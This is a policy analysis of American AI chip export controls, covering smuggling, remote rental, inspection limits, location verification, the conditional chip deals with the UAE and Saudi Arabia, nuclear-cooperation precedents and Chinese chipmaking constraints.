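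Chipmakers objected mainly to the breadth of the rule. The Semiconductor Industry Association complained to BIS that the quotas covered mainstream products regardless of use or cluster size, including consumer products and older chips already in use around the world (SIA, 2025). Allies objected to the tiers, which put 17 of the European Union's 27 members, including Poland, in the middle tier even though the EU is a single market. Egan (2025) argues in *Global Compute and National Security* that the caps also showed other governments that Washington was able and willing to control their access to computing, and reports that even close allies were calling for alternatives to American suppliers. The rule, which was meant to make the spread of chips manageable, may therefore have strengthened the case for national programmes.

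The decision not to enforce the rule came in May 2025, two days before most of its requirements were due to apply. Morrison Foerster links the decision to protests from industry and allies.

### Sales to third countries in December 2026

No country now has a cap on American chips, but the licence rules treat similar buyers very differently.

A Polish company can buy any number of accelerators for a data centre in Poland without a licence, provided it does not rent too much of the capacity to Chinese companies. A Malaysian company needs a licence for even one advanced chip in Malaysia, but an American company with a data centre there does not, as long as the supplier sends BIS monthly reports. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of BIS's November rule, justifies the licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries by a "higher-than-normal risk of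 diversion".

This approach burdens far fewer buyers than the Diffusion Rule would have, but it relies on BIS knowing where diversion happens. A smuggler who finds Malaysia too difficult can set up a company in an unlisted country. BIS can add countries to the list, and it threatens those that tolerate evasion with import restrictions and a lower status in the export control system. But it would normally act only after the chips had gone, whereas the Diffusion Rule's country caps would have limited the loss in advance.

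### Renting instead of buying

According to National Law Review, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand were regularly among the ten largest importers of advanced AI chips after the United States tightened its controls in 2023. Many of the new data centres sold computing time to China, a practice companies believed was legal. Import figures alone do not show whether chips were used for these sales or smuggled, because in both cases the chips arrive in Southeast Asia and China benefits.

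BIS now says some of the trade was already illegal. It interprets the October 2023 ban on exports "for an entity" headquartered in China to cover any case where such a company buys the chips or remotely uses more than half of a data centre's computing power. Holland & Knight note that BIS wants companies that interpreted the phrase more narrowly to report themselves.

The November 2026 rule sets a lower licensing threshold of 12 million TPP, the maximum computing power of about 750 H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). Existing data centres above the threshold have 90 days to get a licence, and BIS will consider applications case by case. Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt.

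The exporter must find out who the data centre's customers are and who owns or controls them. If the data centre cannot or will not provide this information, BIS presumes that the exporter knows of a violation. The duty extends beyond direct customers. If a Singaporean start-up trains a model for a Chinese company, that counts as Chinese use, even if the start-up signed the rental contract.

The size of the threshold matters because a company can do a lot with what remains below it. At the speed that SK Telecom planned for A.X K1, 750 H200s running for 90 days would perform

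750 × 3.84 × 10¹⁴ × 7.8 × 10⁶ seconds ≈ 2.2 × 10²⁴ FLOP,

about what it took to train A.X K1. A Chinese company could thus train a model of that size on rented chips without triggering the licence requirement. Training Grok 4 would take the same 750 chips around 55 years. The threshold is therefore low enough to prevent frontier training at a single site, but not to prevent the training of a useful model.

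The threshold will also allow more capability over time. Egan cites research showing that the computing needed for a given capability halves about every eight months, so a fixed amount of computing can do 2.8 times as much after a year. If that continues, 750 chips at the end of 2028 would do the work of about 6,000 today.

The Remote Access Security Act, which BIS had wanted Congress to pass, would give the rule a firmer legal basis by explicitly extending the 2018 export control law to the use of chips through cloud services. WilmerHale notes that the bill has some support from both parties but had not become law when BIS issued its rule.

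### How many chips are smuggled

The best-known estimate, from the CNAS study *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), is that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a median estimate of 140,000. No customs service counts smuggled chips, so any such total must rely on reported deals and other indirect evidence.

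Prosecutions give a partial lower bound on chip smuggling. In November 2025 the US Justice Department charged four people in Florida over a scheme that it says delivered 400 Nvidia A100 chips to China through Malaysia and Thailand. In a Texas case announced in December, a company and its owner pleaded guilty in connection with exports and attempted exports of H100 and H200 chips worth at least $160 million, which would be roughly 5,000 chips at $30,000 each.

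In a larger New York case from March 2026, prosecutors allege that a Southeast Asian company bought about $2.5 billion worth of servers from an American manufacturer, and that at least $510 million worth went to China within a few weeks in spring 2025. If each chip and its share of the server cost about $40,000, $510 million worth of servers would contain nearly 13,000 chips. Prosecutors also say the conspirators set up dummy servers to deceive auditors.

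Most of these shipments date from late 2024 and the first half of 2025, so they do not test the 2024 estimate directly. But if the allegations are right, three cases account for more chips in about eight months than the low end of the range for a full year. That makes the lowest estimates hard to believe, at least for 2025. The cases are much weaker evidence about the top of the range, because nobody knows what share of smugglers gets caught.

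Some of the incentive to smuggle chips into China may have changed in January 2026. According to the Federal Register (2026), the Trump administration then allowed sales of the H200 to China on conditions that include screening by the Chinese buyer to stop unauthorised remote use. Buyers have less reason to smuggle a chip they can buy legally. But newer chips, which a frontier developer would most want, remain restricted.

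### One officer and many sites

As of 2025, BIS had one export control officer to cover all of Southeast Asia. If BIS can visit k of the N sites in a region each year and chooses them at random, any given site has a k/N chance of a visit each year and a 1 − (1 − k/N)ᵗ chance of at least one visit in t years. An officer making one visit a week, which is probably optimistic given the travel and paperwork, would make about 50 a year.

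| Sites in the region | Chance of a visit in one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 25% | 58% |
| 1,000 | 5% | 14% |

BIS would need twenty officers, each making 50 visits a year, to visit 1,000 sites annually. With only one such officer, and if inspectors recognise missing or fake servers only half the time, the yearly chance of detection at any one site is 2.5 per cent. A smuggler can also move a shipment within weeks of its arrival, long before the average visit.

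Real inspectors target suspicious sites rather than choosing at random. If BIS could identify the most suspicious 100 of the 1,000 sites and spend 40 of its 50 visits on them, each would face a 40 per cent chance of a visit in a year, compared with 5 per cent under random selection. The warning signs are sometimes public. Megaspeed's assets grew about ninetyfold in roughly a year, to almost $3 billion, according to Singapore corporate records that AP cites.

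National programmes add sites, but a government supercomputer with a published chip count and a ministry in charge is presumably easier to check than a data hall rented by a little-known company. Chips would be harder to track if a programme distributed them to dozens of universities and start-ups. Follow-up after inspections can also be a bottleneck, as BIS took more than a year to act after it inspected Megaspeed.

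### Would a dependent state police diversion?

A government that needs American chips for its own programme has something to lose if its companies divert them. Let L be the value to the country of continued access, q the increase in the risk of losing it if the government tolerates diversion, and B what the country gains from tolerance, including the saved cost of enforcement. A self-interested government will police diversion when

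qL > B.

A national programme that relies on foreign chips raises L, so more programmes could mean more governments willing to help. The effect disappears if q is small, either because Washington rarely detects diversion or because it restricts the country whatever its government does.

Singapore's behaviour fits this argument only partly. It says it began investigating Megaspeed before it knew of American interest in the company, and in February 2025 it charged three men with fraud by false representation in a related investigation into servers. But the Ministry of Home Affairs' statement, *Singapore’s Investigations into Alice Huang (Huang Le) and Megaspeed International Pte Ltd* (2026), stresses the country's reputation as a trading hub, not access to chips for its own AI projects. The ministry also says that Singapore does not enforce other countries' unilateral export controls. Its police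 can act against a company that lies about where servers are going, but openly sending them on may break no Singaporean law.

Malaysia has gone further in regulating the chips themselves. In July 2025 it began requiring permits for the export and transshipment of American AI chips. Its trade ministry checks for illegal re-exports and makes routine verification visits to data centres, and in November 2026 the trade minister said that operators would have to disclose their chip imports and power use. Power figures are a useful check because a data centre with missing equipment should draw less power than expected. A server with eight H100s draws up to about 10 kilowatts, so a hall that supposedly runs 1,000 such servers at full load should draw around 10 megawatts.

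The timing suggests that Malaysia was responding to American pressure. Its permit requirement followed reports that Washington was planning chip restrictions on Malaysia and Thailand, and its disclosure requirement came during the Megaspeed scandal. This fits the idea that dependence gives governments a reason to act, but Malaysia also had other interests to protect, including foreign investment in its data centres and its trade with the United States. Neither country is good evidence that having a national AI programme is what leads a government to act.

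The November rule may also have weakened the incentive to enforce controls, because BIS put both countries on the licence list despite their enforcement efforts. If Malaysian officials conclude that Malaysia would have been listed anyway, they have less reason to spend money on further checks. Publishing conditions for leaving the list would probably encourage them more than threatening additional penalties.

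### Checking a chip's location remotely

Location verification would let a supplier or regulator check where chips are without visiting them. In the usual proposal, a trusted server sends a chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key stored in its hardware and returns. The signature shows which chip answered, and the delay limits how far away it can be. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a chip that completes the round trip within t milliseconds must be within about 100t kilometres of the server.

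Shenzhen is about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, so a chip in Shenzhen could not respond to a server in Singapore in less than 26 milliseconds. A chip across the strait in Malaysia could respond in a few milliseconds. Slow networks can make a legitimate chip look farther away than it is, but a smuggler cannot make a distant chip look closer without extracting its key or otherwise defeating the hardware.

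Location checks would work well against large-scale smuggling to China and poorly against short moves, such as from an approved data centre to an unapproved one in the same city. A chip that never connects to a network cannot respond to a check. A missing response would be suspicious, but the chip could also be broken, in storage or in a secure government facility. National programmes that isolate their systems for security would produce many such cases. The checks would also miss remote access, because a rented chip stays in its approved location.

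In December 2025 Reuters reported that Nvidia had developed location software that customers could choose to install. An optional tool does little against a buyer who intends to divert the chips. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) describes the Chip Security Act, a US bill still going through Congress in April 2026, which would require companies to verify that AI chips remain in authorised locations. The article argues that controlling hardware alone is no longer enough, since developers can get more from the chips they have, and recommends that governments also control who can use powerful models and cloud computing.

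### Training across many small sites

Controls designed to detect large clusters are based on the assumption that training needs many chips in one place. Chips are normally kept together because, in ordinary training, they work on different parts of the data and exchange their updates after every step, often every few seconds. For a model with 72 billion weights at two bytes each, one full exchange is 144 gigabytes, which would take about 19 minutes over a one-gigabit-per-second connection.

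Newer methods let each site train its own copy of the model for many steps before the sites combine their results. Combining every 500 steps instead of every step cuts the traffic between sites by a factor of 500, and compression reduces it further. However, the copies diverge between exchanges, which can make training less efficient.

In 2025 the American start-up Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-2, a model with 32 billion weights, on computers in many places. It started from an existing Chinese open-weight model and improved it by reinforcement learning, in which the model generates answers and learns from their scores. Generating answers is much of the work, and separate machines can do it with little communication. *Covenant-72B* (2026) describes a harder case, in which participants trained a model with 72 billion weights from scratch over the ordinary internet, on about 1.1 trillion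 tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this took about 4.8 × 10²³ FLOP, roughly a quarter of the computing used for A.X K1 and a thousandth of the estimate for Grok 4.

These results do not show that anyone can train a frontier model this way. Matching Grok 4 in 90 days would take more than 220 sites with 750 H200s each, even if the sites could work together over long distances without any loss of efficiency. But ten such sites could in principle supply ten times the computing used to train A.X K1, and each could stay just within the November threshold.

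BIS counts "linked" data centres together when they share work as a single system, so splitting a training run across one operator's buildings would not avoid the licence requirement. But a company could rent from ten unrelated operators in ten countries, each of which would see only its own part of the run. Heavy traffic between the sites might once have exposed the arrangement, but the methods that make dispersed training practical remove most of that traffic.

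## Chips supplied in return for security commitments

The US government cannot monitor every data centre that holds American chips, so it sometimes asks the buyer and the buyer's government to do some of the monitoring. In a conditional transfer, a state supplies controlled technology in return for commitments on security, use or dealings with third countries. The best-known AI cases involve the United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Saudi Arabia, which have money and energy but make no advanced chips.

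### From the offer to a breach

The supplier offers something the recipient cannot easily get elsewhere, such as a licence for a fixed number of chips or an exemption from licensing. In return, the recipient may agree to keep the chips at particular sites, screen the people who use them, or stop buying from the supplier's rivals. Officials check compliance through site visits, shipping and customer records, or signals from the chips.

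If the recipient breaks a promise, the supplier can stop deliveries or withdraw the exemption. BIS also threatens temporary export bans and blacklisting for people and companies involved in evading its November 2026 rental rule. But the supplier cannot easily take back chips already installed abroad. Nearly all of the penalty is therefore the loss of future supply, and a supplier that delivers everything at once has little left to withhold.

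The condition under which a state polices diversion, qL > B, also applies to its other promises: the chance of a cut-off times the resulting loss must exceed the gain from a breach. But the loss L depends on the recipient's alternatives. If continued supply is worth V and the best substitute is worth A, the recipient keeps its promises when

q(V − A) > B.

Suppose V is 100, A is 20 and q is one half. The recipient's expected loss from a breach is then 40, so a gain of 30 does not make the breach worthwhile. If a rival supplier improves and A rises to 60, the expected loss falls to 20 and the same breach becomes worthwhile, even though the agreement has not changed.

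### How the UAE got its chips

The main Emirati recipient is G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the country's national security adviser. G42 used to have close ties to China. In 2024 it got rid of its Huawei equipment and its stake in ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, according to CoinGape's *UAE’s Top AI Firm G42 Considers Selling Majority Stake to US Companies*, which relays a Bloomberg report. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 the same year and took a seat on its board. Giving up the Huawei equipment and the ByteDance stake was costly and visible, and G42 did it well before it received large numbers of American chips.

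In May 2025 the US and UAE presidents unveiled a plan for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, starting with a 1-gigawatt data centre (U.S. Department of Commerce, *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1*, 2025). Reuters reported at the time that a preliminary agreement would let the UAE import 500,000 advanced Nvidia chips a year, a fifth of them for G42. Permission came more slowly and covered far fewer chips. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised exports of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips to both G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain, presumably 35,000 each (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk as Nvidia Turmoil Threatens UAE*, 2026).

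*UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (The National, 2026) reports that the UAE's ambassador in Washington announced the arrival of a first batch of chips on 8 May 2026. Microsoft had said in November 2025 that its own data centres in the UAE already held the equivalent of 21,500 Nvidia A100s. Who owns the chips matters for control, because an American company can be ordered to shut down its own machines.

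Two months after the first delivery, BIS stopped requiring licences to supply advanced chips to some buyers in the UAE. *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026) exempts Emirati government agencies, G42, its cloud company Core42 and eight American companies. Everyone else there still needs a licence, although BIS says it will look favourably on applications involving MGX, an Emirati investment company.

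BIS gives several reasons for the change, including the UAE's export control system, its investment in the United States and its help in the war against Iran. Only the first concerns chip security. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, points out that the UAE also became the only member of its new country group that belongs to none of the multilateral export control regimes. Leber, Phillips-Robins and Winter-Levy (2026), in *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline*, argue that it is unclear what the United States got in return.

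### Published and reported conditions

Only some of the conditions are in a public legal text. Others are known from what officials and company executives have said about them.

| Condition | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| The chips' final recipient and all end users must be on the approved list | July 2026 rule |
| Controls on prohibited uses and users still apply | July 2026 rule |
| G42 and Core42 lose their approval on 6 April 2027 unless they become US companies or BIS renews it | July 2026 rule |
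| Chips must sit in a "regulated technology environment" with physical and digital safeguards | Statements by officials and Core42 |
| Safeguards against diversion and unauthorised remote access | Statement by G42's chief executive |
| Cryptographic tracking and checks on end users | G42's voluntary plan |

Khaleej Times' *UAE a ‘great American ally’, says US official* (2026) reports that the November 2025 approval depended on the regulated technology environment. Core42's chief executive, Talal Al Kaissi, has also described this environment, along with an assurance agreement between the two governments (Combs, 2026, *US decision to raise UAE export status will strengthen AI security*). Ildenaro.it's *Tecnologia, per il campus di Abu Dhabi arrivano i chip di IA* reports that G42's chief executive, Peng Xiao, said the safeguards against diversion and remote access were already in place.

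The tracking plan dates from February 2026. *White House hails UAE company G42's 'model' work* (Combs, 2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a US under-secretary of state, told Congress the plan would give American policymakers "total transparency" about improper access to G42's clusters. That seems too strong. G42 announced only that it intended to build the system, and a company that designs its own monitoring system has some control over what others can see. Tracking can show where a chip is and which account is using it, but not whether the user is training a translation model or a tool for breaking into networks.

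BIS has an export control officer in the UAE, which is better coverage than in Southeast Asia, where one officer serves the whole region. A few very large sites are also easier to visit than many small ones.

The conditions mostly aim to keep chips away from China and do much less to limit what the UAE itself does with them. The July rule exempts the Emirati defence ministry and armed forces from licensing for advanced chips, so the terms permit military use by the UAE. A state could keep every promise not to divert chips and still use them for surveillance or cyberattacks, unless one of the separate end-use controls applied.

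Nobody outside the government seems to know what "become US companies" means. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Upgrades UAE Export Control Status* (2026) notes that the rule does not define the phrase. Incorporating in Delaware might be enough, or G42 might have to sell a majority stake. EnterpriseAM's *Will G42 become a US company?* (2026) reports that export control experts had never seen such language and that G42 has held exploratory talks about a majority sale. A sale would give American authorities more direct power over G42 than any assurance agreement could, but the UAE would lose control of the company at the centre of its national programme.

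The rule also reduces the number of people who can object. When a company applies to join the approved list, the Commerce Secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the Secretary of State and the president's national security adviser. Ordinary licence applications can also go to the Defense and Energy Departments for review. A former Commerce official told Freifeld that the new system allows no debate within the administration about companies like G42.

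Enforcement then depends on a few people being willing to punish a valued partner. Senator Elizabeth Warren has criticised the deal on these grounds, saying that the Emirati royal behind G42 and MGX secretly bought 49 per cent of World Liberty Financial, the Trump family's crypto company. Even without a conflict of interest, a government that relies on the UAE for military cooperation and investment may hesitate to cut off its chip supply, which would lower q in the formula above.

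### Announced, authorised and running

| | UAE (mainly G42) | Saudi Arabia (Humain) |
|---|---|---|
| Announced | 5 GW campus, with a 1 GW first cluster | 600,000 Nvidia chips, and a 500 MW data centre with xAI |
| Authorised | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips in November 2025, then no licence needed until April 2027 | Up to 35,000 GB300 chips in November 2025 |
| Delivered | A first batch in May 2026, of undisclosed size | No published total |
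| Next stage | First 200 MW, due in 2026 | About 27,000 chips and up to 84 MW, in phases from late 2026 |

The first Emirati cluster, Stargate UAE, is part of a project that G42 is building with OpenAI, Oracle, Nvidia, Cisco and SoftBank. El Colombiano's *¿Por qué ni la guerra frena el auge de la inteligencia artificial* describes the first 200 megawatts as almost finished and quotes an executive at a state AI company saying that work never stopped. The National's *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet* (2026) was more cautious in late October, calling progress unclear and saying that everything beyond the first phase existed only on paper.

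If Humain's planned 84 megawatts are for its 27,000 chips, each chip needs roughly 3.1 kilowatts, including its share of cooling and other equipment. At that rate, the 35,000 chips allowed by the November 2025 licence would use about 109 megawatts, just over half of Stargate's first 200 megawatts. The whole 5-gigawatt campus could power about 1.6 million chips, or 46 times as many.

Xiao expected G42 to add between 200 and 500 megawatts a quarter after the first phase, which would complete the campus in another two and a half to six years. That timetable looks optimistic now that war has reached the UAE. Iranian strikes damaged two Amazon data centres there in March 2026, and an Iranian military video named Stargate as a target in April. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, relays a Reuters report that the single campus will become a network of smaller, hardened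 sites. Dispersal should make the computing harder to destroy, but inspectors will have more sites to visit, some of them underground.

Saudi Arabia's position is weaker than the UAE's. It is not in the country group that the UAE joined in July, and Humain has no exemption like G42's. Humain's authorised chips amount to 6 per cent of the 600,000 it said it would buy. It has to seek further permission as it grows, so Washington keeps more control over the pace of the Saudi programme.

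Even the amounts already authorised would support serious work. If each GB300 sustained 10¹⁵ operations a second, roughly 40 per cent of its 16-bit peak, then 35,000 of them could do the estimated 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP of Grok 4's training in

5 × 10²⁶ / (35,000 × 10¹⁵) ≈ 1.4 × 10⁷ seconds,

or about five and a half months. Neither company has shown that it could manage such a run, and both may prefer to spend their chips on serving customers. But the hardware for a frontier model of 2025 is within a single licence.

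### The American AI Exports Program

The Gulf deals required extensive negotiation between heads of state. The American AI Exports Program is an attempt to sell to many more countries through a standard procedure. President Trump ordered it in July 2025, and the Commerce Department accepted applications from April to June 2026. Consortia of companies had to offer a five-layer package of hardware, data systems, models, security and applications.

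Most of the published requirements apply to the seller. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Commerce Department Invites Proposals For American AI Exports Program* (2026), an American company must lead each consortium, and the package must exclude Chinese companies and technology. The owner of the model must be at least 51 per cent American. The Commerce Department presumes that the hardware qualifies if at least 51 per cent of its value comes from manufacturing in the United States. This threshold could be difficult to meet because Taiwan makes most of the leading chips.

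The Commerce Department also considers export control, end use and cybersecurity when it judges a proposal, as Mondaq's *Commerce Calls For Proposals For American AI Exports Program* explains. But the programme has no standard list of commitments that a foreign government must make before buying, so it sets much looser conditions than the UAE agreement. Buyers get an American system without Chinese parts, and any further commitments must come from the export licence or a separate agreement.

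The US Commerce Department received 78 applications, according to the International Trade Administration's *Commerce Statement on Application Conclusion, Next Steps* (2026). It named the first 33 consortia on 16 November 2026. By then it had renamed the scheme the American SI ("Super Intelligence") Exports Program. Nineteen companies lead the consortia, including Microsoft, IBM, Palo Alto Networks and Snowflake (Free Press Journal's *Microsoft, IBM, Snowflake Among Firms Led By Indian American CEOs Selected* (2026)).

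The department has so far approved packages rather than sales. American diplomats will present the 33 packages to foreign governments as options. Stan (2026) reports in *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* that the consortia get faster export control reviews and priority referrals for federal financing. A second phase, for companies that want support for a single deal and do not offer every layer, opened to applications on 30 November.

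Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026), in *It’s Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program*, warn against using the scheme to approve deals that companies would make anyway. If a company would have sold the same system without government support, that support gains no new commitment from the buyer. The government could test for this by reserving financing and faster licences for buyers who accept checks on how they use the chips.

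Many buyers will resist such checks. Lawfare's *The Sovereignty Gap in U.S. AI Statecraft* (2026) argues that the chips, frontier models and cloud systems in these packages stay under American control, while many governments want national AI to protect themselves against changes in American policy. CNAS's *American AI Exports Need a Sovereignty Solution* (2026) suggests reassuring them with measures including open-weight models, work for local companies and confidential computing, which processes data without exposing it even to the cloud provider.

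These reassurances make oversight harder. A provider that cannot see a hospital's patient records also cannot see a customer preparing a cyberattack, except through billing and usage patterns. An open-weight model lets the buyer work without American servers, so the supplier loses the logs and the ability to cut off access. CNAS recommends that the programme promote only open models that have passed rigorous tests for dangerous capabilities. This would help with today's models, though the buyer could still train them further.

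### When a recipient becomes a supplier

The UAE intends some of this computing for users abroad. In October 2026 Xiao presented AI services as a possible export business for the country, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026). In February 2026 G42 and the American chipmaker Cerebras also announced a UAE-financed supercomputer for India with a speed of 8 exaflops, or 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second. By that headline figure, it would match about 8,000 Nvidia H100s.

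The Indian machine adds another link between the original supplier and the user. The chips remain under American jurisdiction in India, but BIS does not currently require a licence for most Indian buyers, so it has no licence to attach conditions to. An assurance agreement about G42's sites in the Emirates would not automatically cover a site in India under Indian rules. If an Indian tenant misused the computer, the US government could press G42 to act, but G42 might have no right to inspect the tenant's work.

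India is a friendly country with its own export controls, so this machine is probably not a great danger. The same arrangement would be more worrying if the second recipient had a weaker regulator or went on to supply a third. Nuclear suppliers address this with retransfer clauses, which require the original supplier's consent before the recipient passes on material or equipment. A chip agreement could require the same consent for hardware that a recipient finances or operates abroad, even where the chips need no licence.

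Computing services are harder to cover, because the chips stay in Abu Dhabi while the customers may be anywhere. The November 2026 rental rule does not stop customers outside China and the other embargoed countries from using those chips for something dangerous. G42 would be in the best position to notice such use.

Becoming a supplier can also make a recipient more careful to keep its commitments. If G42 sells American-based computing to dozens of countries, it would lose those customers as well as its own projects in a cut-off, which raises V. But Washington might be reluctant to punish G42 if Indian hospitals and ministries would lose their service too.

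### Evidence from civilian nuclear assistance

AI agreements are too new for anyone to know how recipients behave over decades. The closest precedent with a long record is civilian nuclear assistance, in which states supplied reactors, fuel and training in return for promises of peaceful use. Researchers have tried to measure whether this assistance contributed to the spread of nuclear weapons.

Matthew Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) examines more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. He compared countries year by year, accounting for factors such as wealth and military disputes, and found that those with more agreements were more likely to start a weapons programme or acquire a weapon, especially if they also faced security threats. This was true even of help that suppliers regarded as harmless, such as training scientists or building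 power reactors. He argues that aid makes a weapon technically easier to build, which matters most when a government later finds a reason to want one.

Matthew Kroenig's *Importing the Bomb* (2009) examines only sensitive nuclear assistance, defined as help with weapon design, large amounts of weapons-grade material, or plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium. Countries that received such assistance, as Israel did from France and Pakistan did from China, were more likely to acquire nuclear weapons. This gives less reason to worry about ordinary reactors and suggests that suppliers can reduce the danger by withholding particular technologies.

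Nicholas Miller reached a more reassuring conclusion in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017). He found that between 1954 and 2000, countries with nuclear energy programmes were not significantly more likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons. He accepts that such programmes increase technical ability, but argues that they also bring in foreign inspectors and suppliers, who may detect a secret weapons project, and give the country an energy supply that sanctions could disrupt.

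These findings partly concern different things, because a country can sign many agreements without ever building a power station, and an energy programme can develop with little foreign aid. Cause and effect are also hard to separate. A government that already wants a weapon has a reason to seek civilian help, and statistical controls for military disputes and rivalry capture only some of that motive.

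The word "rarely" is also compatible with a large relative effect. Suppose, for illustration, that a country without aid has a 0.1 per cent chance of starting a weapons programme each year, and one with aid has a 0.3 per cent chance. Over 30 years, the chances are 3 per cent and 8.6 per cent. Aid nearly triples the risk, yet more than nine recipients in ten do not start a programme in that time. This does not fully reconcile the studies, since Miller found no significant increase, but with so few weapons programmes in the data, a real effect could easily be missed.

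India's 1974 nuclear test shows how a commitment to peaceful use can fail. Canada had supplied a research reactor in the 1950s and the United States had supplied heavy water for it, both for peaceful purposes. India used plutonium from the reactor in the test, which it called a peaceful explosion. The agreements had not defined "peaceful" precisely enough to settle whether such a test was allowed. A chip agreement that bans "misuse" without defining it would have the same weakness.

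South Korea is a better example for Miller. In the mid-1970s it planned to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, but it depended on American support for its power reactors. Washington threatened to withhold that support, and South Korea dropped the plan. The threat worked because South Korea wanted support that the United States had not yet delivered.

### What carries over to chips

Kroenig's distinction between sensitive and ordinary nuclear aid is difficult to apply to AI. The UAE accepted such a distinction in its 2009 nuclear agreement with the United States, in which it gave up enrichment and reprocessing but could still run power stations. A chip supplier cannot withhold the sensitive part in the same way, because the same accelerator can run a school's tutoring software or train a model to find software flaws. The nearest equivalent may be choosing who operates the computers.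 If an American company runs them for Emirati customers, the customers get the service but their government does not get the machines.

Chips are also harder to monitor than nuclear material. Nuclear inspectors can measure material against a threshold, since the International Atomic Energy Agency treats 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a first bomb. Inspectors can count chips, but no similar threshold separates peaceful from dangerous computing. An operator can also switch a cluster from one job to another within hours and leave no physical trace.

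Power reactors and AI accelerators differ most in how they depend on continued supply. A typical reactor can last for 60 years, but it needs new fuel every one to two years and stops without it. An accelerator needs no fuel from its maker, so a cluster keeps running after a cut-off until its parts fail. However, the recipient falls behind others. If leading companies doubled their computing power every year, the computing power of a country with a fixed stock of chips would fall to an eighth of its former size relative to theirs in three years.

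But the same chips would become more useful in absolute terms as methods improved. If the computing needed for a given capability keeps halving every eight months, after three years 35,000 chips will be able to do what would take about 790,000 with today's methods, provided they still work and their owner has access to the new methods. A cut-off would therefore hurt a recipient that wanted to stay at the frontier much more than one that only wanted a particular harmful capability, since the second might only have to wait for methods to improve.

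The main objection to conditional transfer as a way of limiting dual-use risk is that the recipient keeps the data centres and trained engineers if the relationship ends. The supplier helps build the data centres and train the engineers in return for visibility and political alignment, which it gains at the beginning, when the recipient has few chips and wants many more. Refusing to supply the chips would avoid this only if the recipient could not buy comparable equipment from someone else, and it would leave the supplier with no inspectors or records in the country.

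The nuclear record also shows that a recipient can avoid one supplier's conditions by turning to another. The United States had agreed to provide fuel for India's Tarapur power station, but a 1978 law required recipients to accept inspections at all their nuclear sites, and India refused. In 1982 France agreed to supply the fuel instead, and India kept the station running without accepting the American condition.

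G42's willingness to discuss selling a majority stake suggests that American leverage over the UAE is still strong. The Emirati ambassador has said that his country is "not hedging" (The National's *UAE doubles down on US tech and AI ambitions amid Iran war* (2026)). That could change if Chinese chips became good enough and China could spare them for export. Nine-month approvals like G42's at least let Washington reconsider before the next large delivery, but the recipient will have more computing power installed at each renewal.

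## Domestic production after supply is denied

Critics of export controls argue that refusing to sell chips to a country makes it self-sufficient sooner, because the refusal pushes it to make its own.

According to this argument, companies in the target country lose their foreign supplier and have to buy worse products from local makers. These guaranteed sales, usually along with subsidies, pay for factories and engineers. The makers learn from each production run and from their customers' complaints. Eventually the local product is good enough that customers would not go back to the foreign one, and the state that imposed the controls has lost both the sales and the leverage.

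Each step can fail. Customers may smuggle the foreign product or rent it abroad, which leaves less demand for local makers. Subsidies may go to companies that never make anything useful. Local makers also need tools to learn with, and the controlling state can refuse to supply those too. A ban on chips alone gives local chipmakers a captive market, while a ban on chipmaking machines and parts limits how much they can produce for it. The United States has applied both kinds of ban to China since October 2022.

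### What a chipmaker has to replace

Lithography machines print circuit patterns on silicon with light, and shorter wavelengths can print finer patterns. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which use a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres, compared with 193 nanometres for older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines. According to Dylan's *Challenges to Chokepoints*, EUV machines are hard to copy because the light source has more than 450,000 components and fires a laser at droplets of tin 50,000 times a second, and because only the German company Zeiss can make the mirrors.

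ASML has needed a licence to sell EUV machines to China since 2019. SMIC, China's leading chip manufacturer, instead uses DUV machines and exposes the same layer several times to print finer features, which is slow and causes more defects. Epoch AI puts SMIC's best process at 113 million transistors per square millimetre, about half the density of the Taiwanese process used for Nvidia's newest chips, and expects that ratio to last until 2030. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a Chinese team had built a prototype that could generate EUV light but had not yet made working chips.

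High-bandwidth memory (HBM) consists of stacked memory dies that sit beside the processor and feed it data. The leading makers are South Korea's SK Hynix and Samsung and America's Micron, and US rules have cut China off from their latest products. Huawei, China's largest designer of AI chips, has responded by making two versions of its current accelerator, the Ascend 950. The 950PR processes users' questions, which takes a lot of calculation per byte of data, so it can use slower memory that is easier to obtain. The 950DT generates the answers and uses HBM, which is scarce.

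Yield is the share of dies on a silicon wafer that work. If defects fall at random with density D, a die of area A works with probability

Y = e^(−DA),

so large dies suffer most. For illustration, suppose a factory has 0.2 defects per square centimetre. A die of 665 square millimetres, the size in Huawei's previous chip, then works 26 per cent of the time, and one of 400 square millimetres, the size in the Ascend 950, works 45 per cent of the time. The smaller design gets about 70 per cent more working silicon from each wafer, but each die can do less. SMIC is also slow. According to Tom's Hardware, JP Morgan estimates that it takes about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a packaged Ascend processor, against three months for similar work at Taiwan's TSMC.

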